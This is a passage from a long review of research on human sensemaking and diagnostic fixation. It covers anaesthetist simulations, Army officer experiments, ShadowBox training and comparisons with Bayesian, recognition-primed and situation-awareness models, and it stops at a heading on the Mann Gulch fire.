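Klein and colleagues borrow a possible remedy from Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, who called it "snap-back" in 1997. If the first diagnosis is wrong, anomalies will persist and increase, and explaining them away will take more and more effort, until the person loses faith in the story and starts looking for another, or becomes more willing to consider one they had dismissed. Joe's arrival at the Ohio River fits this description well.

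But nobody has said how much strain is too much, so we cannot use the idea to predict when a person will snap back, or whether they will do it in time. Joe did it only when he was already far off course. The crew of Flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes between the first alarm and hitting the sea. Snap-back also requires that anomalies leave some trace after a person has explained them away. If people forget each one as soon as they have an excuse for it, the strain may never build up.

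### Thirty-nine anaesthetists and a blocked tube

A study of trainee anaesthetists in a simulated operating theatre gives better evidence about how people get stuck. Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, set out to reduce fixation among the trainees. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports the main results.

In a simulation, 39 advanced trainees each took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin. Her oxygen level began to fall. The cause could have been an asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant, but there was evidence against each of these. In fact, mucus was partly blocking the breathing tube, which let through too little air to keep her alive. Rudolph tracked what the trainees said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests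 as they worked, and went through the video with them afterwards. She then sorted the trainees into four groups.

| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Doctors who solved the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
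| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The stalled doctors could hardly think of a diagnosis. The fixated doctors quickly chose a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it, often repeating the same step. The largest group jumped from one diagnosis to the next without testing or treating any of them thoroughly. Rudolph calls this diagnostic vagabonding, a term that follows Dietrich Dörner's work on public officials. The adaptive doctors committed to a diagnosis long enough to work through several steps of the standard procedure for it, and those steps also test whether the diagnosis is right.

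The usual advice against fixation, to consider more possibilities, seems incomplete, because the doctors in this study who considered the most possibilities all failed. This doesn't show that having few ideas is better, since the adaptive doctors considered five diagnoses on average, only about one fewer than the vagabonds. The two groups differed much more in how far they pursued each diagnosis, so the results support testing a diagnosis properly more strongly than they support committing to one early.

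Rudolph also did not assign the doctors to groups, so these results are not quite those of an experiment on ways of thinking. She developed the typology in the last part of her project, after revising her original theory. She classed doctors as adaptive partly because they took more steps of the procedure, which was also how a doctor would find the plug, so some link between the adaptive style and success was built into the categories. The adaptive doctors may also simply have been better anaesthetists. A firmer test would be to train a randomly chosen group of doctors to follow one diagnosis through several steps before leaving it, and then check whether more of them cleared the tube.

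### The simulation

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll then built a computer model of a doctor with a leading diagnosis and one alternative, to see whether one process could produce all four patterns. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009) presents the theory, and the 2008 version gives the equations.

The simulated doctor does three things at once. *Acting* means working through the steps for the leading diagnosis, which produces evidence. *Interpreting* means adjusting the plausibility of that diagnosis, P, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. *Cultivating* means raising the plausibility of an alternative diagnosis, which happens more slowly when P is high. If the alternative becomes more plausible than the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts its steps from the beginning.

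The important part is how the doctor reads the evidence. Let C be the support that the steps taken so far give to the leading diagnosis. As the doctor completes more steps, C moves towards 1 if the diagnosis is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. The doctor gives this evidence a weight, W, which falls as the diagnosis becomes more plausible:

W = (1 − P)^e

The exponent e sets how strongly belief crowds out evidence. The plausibility that the doctor reads from the evidence, N, is then:

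N = C × W + (1 − W)

P moves towards N over a couple of minutes. Because of the second term, any weight the evidence loses counts as full confirmation of the diagnosis. This creates a reinforcing loop, since the doctor gives less weight to the evidence as the diagnosis becomes more plausible, which makes it more plausible still. Evidence from further steps can work against the loop by pulling P down, and the alternative diagnosis also works against it by steadily gaining plausibility.

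Suppose a wrong diagnosis has reached a plausibility of 0.8, but the steps so far support it only to 0.2. With e at 1, W is 0.2 and N is 0.84, so the doctor becomes more confident despite the evidence. Confidence falls with e at 0.5, where N is about 0.64, and falls quickly with e at 0.15, where N is about 0.37.

Morrison and colleagues ran the model with a fixed sequence of diagnoses in which only the fourth was correct. With e at 0.5, the doctor rejected the three wrong diagnoses and settled on the right one, but with e at 1, the doctor never moved past the first. With e at 0.15, the doctor quickly rejected the first three and then rejected the correct one too, because the next diagnosis gained plausibility faster than evidence for the correct one came in. The model could also stall if acting and cultivating were both very slow, but Morrison and colleagues did not pursue this because they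 had only two stalled doctors to compare it with.

So the doctor needs some bias towards the current diagnosis to stay with it while the evidence comes in. This means confirmation bias can be useful, although it is often treated purely as a defect. How much bias is useful depends on speed. Morrison and colleagues changed only the time the vagabonding doctor needed for the steps, from 1 minute to 16. The doctor kept the correct diagnosis when the steps were faster and rejected it when they were slower. When new alternatives came to mind very quickly, the doctor had to act very fast to avoid vagabonding.

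The fixated run is less informative because the modellers in effect assumed fixation when they set e to 1. At that value, the difference between N and P is C × (1 − P), which is never negative, so contrary evidence can slow the rise in confidence but cannot reverse it. With any value below 1, enough contrary evidence will lower P, which is a gradual version of snap-back. In the model, that evidence comes only from taking further steps. The fixated doctors in the operating theatre took an average of two different steps, so they may have stayed wrong partly because they had produced so little evidence against their explanation.

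Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to choose between versions of their model. In their model, they could also produce fixation by making the doctor slower to think of alternatives, without making the doctor more biased. The two kinds of fixated doctor might look identical in Rudolph's data, but they would need different help. A doctor who discounts the evidence needs to learn to notice this, while one who cannot think of another diagnosis may just need to know more medicine. Rudolph thinks that failures of the first kind, in reflection and communication, matter more than gaps in technical knowledge.

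## What experts do differently from novices

Experts may reason differently from novices, or they may reason in much the same way but know more. Fixated doctors, likewise, may need either better reasoning or more medical knowledge. The answer matters, for example, to a hospital that wants its physicians to catch an AI system's wrong diagnoses, because it could perhaps teach a way of reasoning in a short course, but knowledge of many cases takes years to acquire.

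Klein's group favours the view that experts know more. Phillips and Battaglia say that experts have more fragments of causal knowledge, and more accurate ones, so they can build better frames. They cite a 1984 experiment in which Feltovich and colleagues gave physicians cases containing a test result whose textbook interpretation was wrong given the patient's history. The experienced physicians understood what the history implied and made the correct diagnosis, while the less experienced ones did not.

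Most of the direct evidence comes from three experiments that Klein Associates, the company Klein founded, ran with US Army information operations officers. These officers try to influence the decisions of people in other countries, so they first have to work out how those people decide.

### Eleven officers thinking aloud

In one experiment, 11 officers thought aloud as they read a stream of situation reports that mixed three story lines. The researchers split the transcripts into single ideas and classed each as restating facts, sensemaking or deciding what to do. Experts devoted a smaller share of their ideas to sensemaking than novices did (68 per cent against 78 per cent) and a larger share to decisions (22 per cent against 11 per cent).

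The p-value for this difference was .063, so a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time if experts and novices were alike. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. The true p-value is probably higher, because the test treated every idea as a separate observation even though all the ideas came from the same 11 people.

Experts also tended to finish working out what was happening before they proposed any action, while novices mixed the two. The researchers numbered each officer's ideas in order and compared the average position of decisions with that of sensemaking. Decisions came about 13 places later than sensemaking for experts and 4 places later for novices, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .101). Longer transcripts can also produce larger gaps, so officers who talked more might appear to separate sensemaking from decisions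 more clearly.

This result partly conflicts with an earlier study of twelve information operations officers. Phillips and Battaglia report that the experts in that study acted to influence the situation while they were still trying to understand it, whereas the novices passively received the messages. In both studies, experts paid more attention to action than novices did, but the timing differed.

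In other respects the two groups looked similar. Elaborating a frame accounted for 64 per cent of the experts' sensemaking ideas, questioning it for 32 per cent and comparing frames for 5 per cent. The figures for novices were 61, 37 and 2 per cent. Experts followed no more of the story lines than novices did. They used somewhat fewer hedging words, which does not support the idea that experts succeed by being less sure of themselves.

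### The governor's loyalty

The next experiment had 60 participants. Twenty were laypeople from around Dayton, Ohio, 23 were novices who had nearly completed their training in information operations, and 17 had used that training in the field. The novices had already served in the Army for almost 13 years on average.

All the participants read about a real provincial governor in Afghanistan. He had supported the Afghan government and had no record of raising militias or trafficking drugs. But people had seen him with adversaries of the United States more than once, he had left town for two or three weeks, and he gave a roundabout answer when an American officer confronted him. Participants explained aloud how they understood the situation and what else they wanted to know.

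| | Laypeople | Novices | Field-experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses considered (average) | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Considered that he was pro-US | 50% | 17% | 47% |
| Questioned the evidence against him | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Wanted to suspend judgment | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| Initial confidence, out of 100 (average) | 53.2 | 68.5 | 70.6 |

The clearest difference was in attention to culture (p = .003). The field group also considered more hypotheses than the novices (p = .033), but the laypeople did not differ reliably from either group, so the number of hypotheses did not simply rise with experience. The novices considered the fewest and were the least likely to accept that the governor might be friendly, yet they began almost as confident as the field group. Perhaps their training had given them a standard reading of such cases before they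 had the experience to doubt it, though we cannot determine this from the experiment.

The evidence for the other differences is weaker. The field group questioned the evidence against the governor more often than the laypeople did, with a p-value of .052. The result on suspending judgment depends on a category that the two raters agreed on only 56 per cent of the time before they discussed their ratings. Random yes-or-no guesses would match about half the time. The researchers also made many comparisons, so a few would probably have come out near .05 by chance.

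### Asking why the bus was empty

Sieck, Peluso and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Questioning Strategies for Making Sense of a Surprise*, report how the same 60 people interpreted the case of the Kosovo school bus. The researchers did not tell participants that the students' mothers decided who rode. They looked for two questions that would lead towards this answer: why the students had stopped riding, and whether someone else was influencing their decision.

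Among the field-experienced officers, 23 per cent asked why, compared with 4 per cent of novices and 10 per cent of laypeople. The officers also asked the other question more often, at 23 per cent, compared with 9 per cent of novices and 5 per cent of laypeople. These figures exclude four officers whom colleagues had nominated as experts, two of whom asked each question. The label "expert" was doubtful, because several participants, including some of the nominees, said the field was too new and complicated to have experts.

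The percentages are based on very few people. Counting the nominated experts, 5 of the 17 officers with field experience asked why, compared with 3 of the other 43 participants. Sieck and colleagues report a p-value of .02. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about .035, and would give about .09 if one of those five officers had not asked.

Only three of the 60 participants suggested that the families decided, and field experience made no difference to accuracy. Sieck and colleagues reasonably conclude that the experienced officers were not just remembering the answer. The experiment showed who asked a useful question. But the participants had only a page of text and nobody answered their questions, so it could not test whether asking a useful question would have helped them find the answer.

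Kevin Dunbar's studies of scientific discovery, which inspired the bus experiment, come closer to that. In 1993 he asked people to find out how some genes control others, using simulated experiments. The participants started with the same wrong hypothesis that the biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob had once held, and their experiments produced results that contradicted it. None of those who kept trying to support the hypothesis found the real mechanism, while those who switched to trying to explain the unexpected results tended to find it. Unlike the officers, Dunbar's participants could run another experiment and learn from the result.

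Dunbar later watched biologists work in their own laboratories and found that the more experienced ones were much more willing to give up their original hypothesis when the results contradicted it. Observing scientists at work gives better evidence about real expertise than a written scenario does. But a scientist who gives up a hypothesis can usually test another one next week, while an officer or a physician may have to act on the current explanation.

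### Whether the process is the same

The researchers concluded from the Army experiments that experts and novices use broadly similar strategies, and Phillips and Battaglia had already attributed the experts' advantage to richer knowledge. The evidence for similar strategies is weak because it rests largely on finding no significant difference in a study of 11 people, which could easily have missed a real one. The researchers also had a category for noticing an anomaly, but none of the officers' remarks fell into it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how experts respond to contrary data, which is where fixation begins.

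The developers of the model also ran the experiments and chose the categories. The raters in the governor experiment did not know the hypotheses, which reduces the risk that they saw what the researchers hoped for. But raters who sort thoughts into elaborating, questioning and comparing will tend to find both groups doing these things, because almost any attempt to understand something involves them.

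The bus results, if they hold up, suggest that the process does differ in one way. Knowledge could explain why experienced officers asked who was making the decision, since they may have worked in places where families decide such things. But asking why the students had stopped riding doesn't seem to require special knowledge. Any layperson could have asked that, but most didn't. Dunbar's experienced biologists likewise knew more biology, but they also handled a surprising result differently.

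In *Collaborative sense making*, Baber (2015) used the data/frame model to compare teams of conference attendees with teams of military intelligence officers on an intelligence exercise. Diagrams of the links between people and events seemed to shift the teams' style of reasoning as the exercise went on, and the shift was clearer among the officers. This is some evidence that experience changes how people reason as well as what they know. But the officers differed from the conference attendees in more than experience, and a team may not reason as its members do individually.

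Pontis and Blandford's design could help separate the two explanations, because each participant knew a lot about one of the two fields and little about chemistry. Nobody replaced a frame in either field, which is consistent with a common process, but the tasks may have given participants little reason to change their minds.

It seems likely that experts and novices can do the same things with a frame, but that experience affects when they do them. Knowledge must account for much of this difference in timing, since people who know what normally happens can more easily notice when it doesn't. The experiments do not show that knowledge accounts for the whole difference.

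### Learning from experts' readings

If experts differ from novices in what they notice and ask, learners might benefit from interpreting a case themselves and then comparing their interpretation with an expert's. Phillips and Battaglia tried this with a scenario about Bosnian refugee camps, in which sewage problems lead to a cholera outbreak. Trainees wrote a response to each of eleven situation reports and then read how four experts had interpreted the same report. The trainees were engaged, although their attention flagged after about an hour. The researchers had no opportunity to test whether the exercise improved the trainees' knowledge.

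ShadowBox is a more developed version of this idea. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it to prepare firefighters for unusual emergencies such as earthquakes. A scenario stops at several points, and each time the trainee ranks a few options, such as goals to pursue or cues to watch, and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts, who don't have to be present, ranked the same options and why.

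In 2008 Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire lieutenants. On the last of four scenarios, the 14 who had been seeing the expert panel's answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who had not. He did not adjust for the groups' starting scores, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand.

Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested whether the method works without an instructor to lead the discussion. Marines spent about three hours on four scenarios about dealing with civilians abroad. Twenty-nine saw the experts' answers after each decision, and 31 never did. In the group that saw the answers, the share of first choices that matched the experts' rose from .46 in the first scenario to .59 in the last. The other group finished at .44, a significant difference (p = .02).

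The comparison has some weaknesses. Klein and Borders say they randomly assigned Marines at each of two bases, but everyone who saw the experts' answers was at Camp Lejeune, while about half of the others were at Camp Pendleton. They checked for a difference between the bases and found none. Among the Marines without feedback, more than half gave answers less like the experts' as the session went on, so boredom or fatigue in that group may explain some of the final gap. Each scenario had only three or four decision points, so individual scores are very rough.

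In a second test, 30 Army lieutenants did the exercises on tablets in an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the panel rose from .48 to .58 (p = .04). The test had no comparison group, and all the lieutenants saw the scenarios in the same order, so the last scenario may just have been easier.

The way improvement was measured is a larger problem. Klein and Borders started with eight experts but excluded five whose answers did not reflect the aim of gaining civilians' trust. The score therefore measures how closely trainees agreed with three experts who already held the view the course was teaching. This is a fair test of whether a course can pass on a particular frame, but it doesn't show that the trainees would understand a real encounter better. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they do not know how agreement with the panel translates into performance on the job. Both also worked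 for companies that develop the method.

The results are compatible with the earlier finding that Marine lieutenants improved only at spotting the particular ambush traps they had trained on. Spotting each trap required different knowledge, but building trust was a good approach in all four ShadowBox scenarios, so the Marines could do better on the last one by reusing that idea, without getting better at sensemaking in general.

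The choice of questions in such exercises seems to matter. Klein and Borders report that, in work with child protection caseworkers, questions about what action to take did not distinguish highly skilled caseworkers from ordinary ones very well, because caseworkers tried to follow the guidelines. Questions about which cues to monitor revealed much sharper differences.

But the bus experiment suggests that choosing from a list leaves out part of what experienced people do. The officers who asked why the students had stopped riding had to think of the question themselves, which a trainee doesn't have to do if "find out why they stopped riding" is one of four options. A ShadowBox exercise could instead stop at a surprise and have trainees write down what they want to know before they see any options, although this would be harder to score.

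Phillips and Battaglia suggest adapting another exercise, used by Marvin Cohen and colleagues. A trainee interprets a situation, is told that a crystal ball has shown the interpretation to be wrong, and must find a different explanation for the same data. This gives trainees practice at producing a second frame, but it does not teach them when to look for one, because they have already been told that the first is wrong.

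## How sensemaking differs from models of individual decision-making

In the crystal-ball exercise, trainees have to come up with a new explanation. The standard theory of rational choice assumes a person already has a list of possible explanations and a list of possible actions. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each explanation as evidence comes in. Expected utility theory ranks the actions by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

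### Updating a list that leaves out the answer

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that planners in Kosovo have thought of two reasons why the school bus is nearly empty. Either the students are afraid (probability .6) or their families cannot afford the fare (.4). The planners then learn that the riders disappeared just as the armed escorts withdrew. They judge that this would have a probability of .8 if fear were the cause and .1 if cost were. By Bayes' rule:

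P(fear | evidence) = (.6 × .8) / (.6 × .8 + .4 × .1) = .48 / .52 ≈ .92

The probability that the problem is cost drops to .08. Suppose also that reassuring the students would bring back 50 riders if they are afraid and none if the problem is cost, while a fare subsidy would do the reverse. Reassurance would then bring back an expected 46 or so riders and the subsidy about 4, so the planners should reassure the students.

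The arithmetic is right, but the students' mothers were deciding who rode, so the campaign might not bring anyone back. The planners had not considered this explanation, which in effect gave it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies an explanation's earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so an explanation that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

More evidence may not help. Suppose the students now say they would be happy to ride, and the planners give this answer a probability of .05 if fear is the cause and .3 if cost is. The probability of fear then falls to .67 and that of cost rises to .33. Because the answer is unlikely under either explanation, it should have made the planners doubt both, but it has only made the fare subsidy look better.

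A Bayesian can reply that the planners should add explanations to their list. If someone suggests the mothers, the planners can give that explanation a probability of, say, .2, scale down the other two, and go through the evidence again. With likelihoods of .8 for the timing and .7 for the students' answer, and treating the two as independent given each explanation, the probability that the mothers are the explanation rises to about .80. This shows that Bayes' rule is compatible with reframing and can be used to calculate how strongly to believe the new frame, which the data/frame model cannot, although someone still has to suggest the new explanation first.

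The planners could also reserve some probability for "something else". Burns does this for the analyst trying to explain the small planes near nuclear plants. He gives Al Qaeda a starting probability of .80 and "not Al Qaeda" .20, with likelihoods of .90 and .50, so Al Qaeda rises to .88. After the analyst reads the manual, Burns lowers the likelihood for Al Qaeda to perhaps .01, which would bring its probability down to about .07. The analyst would then be 93 per cent sure that somebody else was flying the planes, but have no idea who. The catch-all can reveal that the list is missing something, but the idea of lost student pilots gave the analyst a reason to look at the routes between airports.

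Bayesian models can represent people as actively seeking information. In Burns's version, a person also predicts what each source of information might reveal and consults the most valuable one. However, the person calculates that value using only the explanations already on the list. If the planners expect the same answer to "who decides whether a student rides?" under both the fear and cost explanations, the question has no value in this model.

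Burns partly explains where hypotheses come from, suggesting that evidence brings to mind the causes a person strongly associates with it, much as an anchor calls up a frame. This works better for causes already in memory than for explanations the person must assemble from fragments. In a later report on the same programme, Burns calls generating hypotheses and estimating likelihoods "arguably the most important steps of all".

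### Recognising a situation and acting on it

Expected utility theory also uses a list of possible actions, and experienced people often do without that list too. In the 1980s the US Army wanted to know how commanders decide under extreme time pressure. Army commanders were hard to watch in action, so Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco studied fireground commanders instead. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that these commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing just two. Hutton reports that only 12 per cent of 156 decision points involved any comparison of options, while in 80 per cent the commander matched the situation to earlier ones and did what had worked before.

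Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes three ways a commander can reach a decision. In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and acts. In the second, the situation is unclear or something violates an expectation, so the commander diagnoses it first. In the third, the commander recognises the situation but is unsure about the obvious action, and imagines carrying it out. If it would fail, the commander adjusts it or considers another action. The commander chooses the first action that seems good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, without checking whether a better one exists.

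The diagnosis version of the model involves sensemaking. A commander who recognises an ordinary kitchen fire can send in a crew with a hose. If the water has no effect, the commander has probably misjudged the fire and needs a better explanation before choosing again. The original model described this step only as pattern matching and story-building, and Hutton describes the data/frame model as partly an attempt to explain it in more detail. Researchers had also noticed that many of the "decisions" people described in interviews were really judgments about what was going on.

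So the two models mostly explain different parts of the same episode. Recognition-primed decision-making explains how someone who understands a situation can act without comparing options, and sensemaking explains how they come to understand it when recognition fails. Hutton concedes that the recognition model may fail in truly novel situations. Experts can find workable solutions in some such situations, which suggests that the model leaves out part of their skill.

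The percentages come largely from interviews about difficult incidents, so they are not general rates. Laboratory research also supports part of the model. In a 1995 experiment by Klein and colleagues, for example, people used their experience to come up with a plausible option first. But neither the interviews nor that experiment shows that the first option is good enough in every field.

### When a first impression deserves trust

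Psychologists in the heuristics-and-biases tradition are sceptical of expert judgment. They compare people's judgments with statistical or logical standards and look for systematic errors. Their scepticism goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. Simple statistical formulas did better in almost every case, although they used only some of the information the clinicians had.

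A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests one reason. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

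Naturalistic researchers like to cite the case of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. By questioning the nurses about particular babies, researchers found a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the heuristics-and-biases approach, and Klein set out to write about their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They conclude that an intuitive judgment deserves trust if the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate. A predictable environment can still involve a lot of chance. For example, a poker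 player cannot know the next card, but some bets are reliably better than others.

By this test, the nurses had good conditions for learning, because infected babies showed recurring signs and laboratory results soon followed. Army information operations officers have worse conditions, since they may never find out why people in another country acted as they did. This fits the bus experiment, in which officers with field experience asked better questions but did not give more correct answers.

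Kahneman and Klein also agree that a person's confidence in a judgment is not a reliable sign that it is accurate. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

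This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on sensemaking, because in the plausibility transition model people stop looking when the story feels right. The model may correctly describe how people stop, but the 2009 article gives a reason not to trust their judgment when they do. People also tend to need sensemaking most when a situation does not match their experience, which is when they have the least reason to trust their intuition.

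Some of the disagreement is about standards and temperament. Heuristics-and-biases researchers compare experts' performance with a formula's, whereas naturalistic researchers usually ask colleagues who the experts are. Asking colleagues makes sense when nobody measures performance, but it can also favor people with good reputations. Kahneman and Klein say their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoys hearing about formal procedures that fail.

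### Knowing a situation and working it out

Situation awareness concerns what a person knows rather than what they choose. Mica Endsley's 1995 model has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The crew of Flight 447 may have heard the stall warning without understanding that the wing had stalled. If so, they had no reason to foresee that holding the nose up would keep them falling.

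In 2006, Klein, Moon and Hoffman described situation awareness as a state of knowledge and sensemaking as the process of reaching it. On this view, the three levels can show what the crew did not know, but they do less to explain why 54 seconds of correct warning did not change the crew's minds.

Endsley replied in 2015 that this misreads her model, which includes the processes that produce awareness as well as the resulting state. She also rejected the idea that people in her model only work upwards from data through the levels. Their goals and mental models guide what they look for, so someone can start with an idea of what is happening and search for the details.

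This reply removes much of the contrast. If awareness includes goal-driven search, both models describe people whose expectations guide their attention and whose observations change their expectations. The researchers still differ in what they examine closely. Endsley's levels are useful for asking whether a pilot knows the aircraft's altitude and where it is heading, and researchers have built measures around such questions. Klein's group writes more about people whose mental models direct their search to the wrong place.

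The bus planners, for example, could know exactly how many students rode each day and what frightened the students, and could correctly predict that the number of riders would stay at 10. They would then get full marks on a test of their awareness that covered only those elements. The test would reveal what the planners had missed only if the person writing it already knew that the mothers mattered. Knowing what to test is easier in a cockpit, where engineers know most of the important variables, than in a village where nobody has yet worked out who makes the decision.

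### Computer models of sensemaking

Burns designed his experiments for ICArUS, a programme to build computer models of sensemaking based on the brain, funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2013) describe one such model in *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*. They built it partly as a prototype for more detailed neural models, using ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. This is a program meant to work like the general machinery of human thought, including memory and attention.

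The model and 45 employees of the MITRE Corporation did the same six tasks. In the early tasks, the employees saw events from two or four groups appear on a map and judged how likely each group was to be behind a new event. In the later tasks, they also got rules for interpreting intelligence. For example, if an intercept picked up "chatter" from a group, that group became seven times as likely as each of the others. They also divided resources among the groups and scored points according to how much they had given to the group responsible.

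The model stores past judgments as small records. To make a new judgment, it retrieves similar records and blends them, which tends to pull extreme answers towards the middle. This made the model too cautious, much as the participants were. Lebiere and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0, where every group seems equally likely, to 1, where one group seems certain. In the first task, Bayes' rule gave an average of .511, while the participants averaged .113 and the model .076.

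Overall, the model matched people's answers well, scoring above .7 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that people spread their probabilities evenly and 1 is a perfect match. It accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in people's certainty scores. In the fifth task it predicted whether people would be more or less certain than Bayes' rule in 39 of 40 cases. Lebiere and colleagues then tested the same model, unchanged, on 103 students at Penn State, and it accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in certainty. This is better evidence than a fit to the original group, because they could not have adjusted the model to suit the new one.

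The model also clearly failed to match people in some ways. When a coloured region on the map favoured one group, people tended to become too certain, while the model's estimates remained too cautious. The model followed the students' probability judgments less closely from trial to trial, and Lebiere and colleagues think the students were probably using some different strategies.

A model can match people's answers without working the way people do. Burns found that a few simple equations predicted people's answers about as well as the best neural models in the programme. One of these equations averages the probabilities from different sources. If one source gives two hypotheses probabilities of .80 and .20, and an independent source gives .60 and .40, Bayes' rule combines them into .86 and .14, while averaging gives .70 and .30. People's answers were close to the average, which is more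 cautious than the Bayesian result. Both blended memories and simple averaging can produce this caution, so we cannot infer from it alone which mechanism people use.

The larger limitation comes from Burns's experiments, which supplied the hypotheses and the rules. In the part of the ACT-R model that revises probabilities, the closest equivalent to a frame is a record of three numbers: a starting probability, an adjustment factor, and the result. This record is very different from the frame that led Joe, the lost student pilot, to treat trees as evidence.

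The absence of real expertise may also explain another of Burns's results. He checked more than a dozen characteristics of 123 participants, including years of experience as an analyst and training in statistics. None was a statistically significant predictor that explained more than a tenth of the variation in performance. Experience may well matter little when the computer has already selected the evidence and the possible explanations, but this result doesn't show that it matters little when analysts have to do that work alone.

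### Whether macrocognition is a separate level

In the ICArUS work, Lebiere and colleagues tried to build sensemaking out of memory retrieval and other components that laboratory psychologists study. If they had fully succeeded, the need for macrocognition as a separate science of thinking at work would be less clear.

Flach (2008), in *Mind the Gap*, took a sceptical view of macrocognition in one of the field's own collections. Laurent and Bianchi (2016), in *Macrocognition through the Multiscale Enaction Model (MEM) Lens*, argue against treating macrocognition as different in kind from microcognition. Influences run in both directions between the supposed levels. For example, a family's social position can affect how large an object looks to someone in a laboratory, and the temperature of a room can affect a complicated financial choice. Scale is also relative, since a researcher who studies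 social networks may regard one person's emotions as small-scale.

Laurent and Bianchi mainly argue against the idea that complex, changing processes belong to macrocognition while microcognition consists of fixed building blocks. They point out that networks of brain cells are also complex and changing.

In the editorial to *Macrocognition*, Ward and colleagues note that the 2003 article had already treated macrocognition and microcognition as two levels of analysis. *The Parietal Cortex in Sensemaking* gives an example of how the two levels can fit together. It calls sensemaking macrocognitive because sensemaking requires many processes, such as attention and memory, to work together, and it treats those processes as more fundamental than sensemaking.

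Hutton goes further than some defenders, repeating a claim from a 2008 overview by Schraagen, Klein and Hoffman that information-processing models give an "incomplete and incorrect understanding" of cognitive work. The two approaches are complementary if those models are merely incomplete, but if they are incorrect, somebody has to identify which parts are wrong. Hutton also acknowledges that the field lacks an overall theory to connect its models.

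The critics seem right that macrocognition is not a separate kind of thinking. A better defence of the field is practical: laboratory researchers had missed recognition-primed decisions.

### Which differences are substantive

| Account | Starts from | Tries to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | A list of explanations, with probabilities and likelihoods | How far evidence should change belief in each |
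| Expected utility | Possible actions, with the probabilities and values of their outcomes | Which action to choose |
| Recognition-primed decision | Experience of similar situations | How people act without comparing options |
| Situation awareness | A person's goals and mental models | What the person knows and expects |
| ICArUS models | Hypotheses and rules from the experimenter | How people's judgments depart from Bayes' rule |
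| Data/frame model | Fragments of knowledge and a few anchors | How people find, keep and replace explanations |

The contrast between state and process is mostly a matter of emphasis, now that Endsley has said her model includes both. So is the contrast between "macro" and "micro", at least as the more modest defenders of those terms use them. Researchers on either side can work in the field or the laboratory, since some studies have tested recognition-primed decisions in the laboratory and others have found biases among working professionals.

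Whether the list of explanations is given in advance affects what a person will count as evidence and which questions seem worth asking, as it did for the planners who never asked who decided. The data/frame model does not fully solve this problem either. Klein's group can describe how people put a new frame together from fragments, but cannot predict which frame a planner will think of, or whether the planner will think of one.

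Judgments of plausibility and probability can also lead to opposite conclusions. To apply Bayes' rule, the captain of the *Vincennes* would have had to account for how much more common airliners are than attacking fighters, but he could judge what felt plausible without doing so.

An experiment could test whether the two approaches work better together. Researchers could give people the bus case and have half of them write down probabilities, including one for "something else", while the other half just explain what happened. Everyone could then question an informant who knows about the mothers. If the people who wrote down probabilities found the answer sooner, this would suggest that assigning a probability to unknown explanations helps people look for them.

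## Sensemaking in teams and organisations that use AI

Bayesian models and the data/frame model mostly describe how one person reasons. At work, people usually share the job of explaining a situation, and one person's correct explanation does little good if nobody else understands it. The best-known example is the forest fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949, which killed 13 men.

### The Mann Gulch fire

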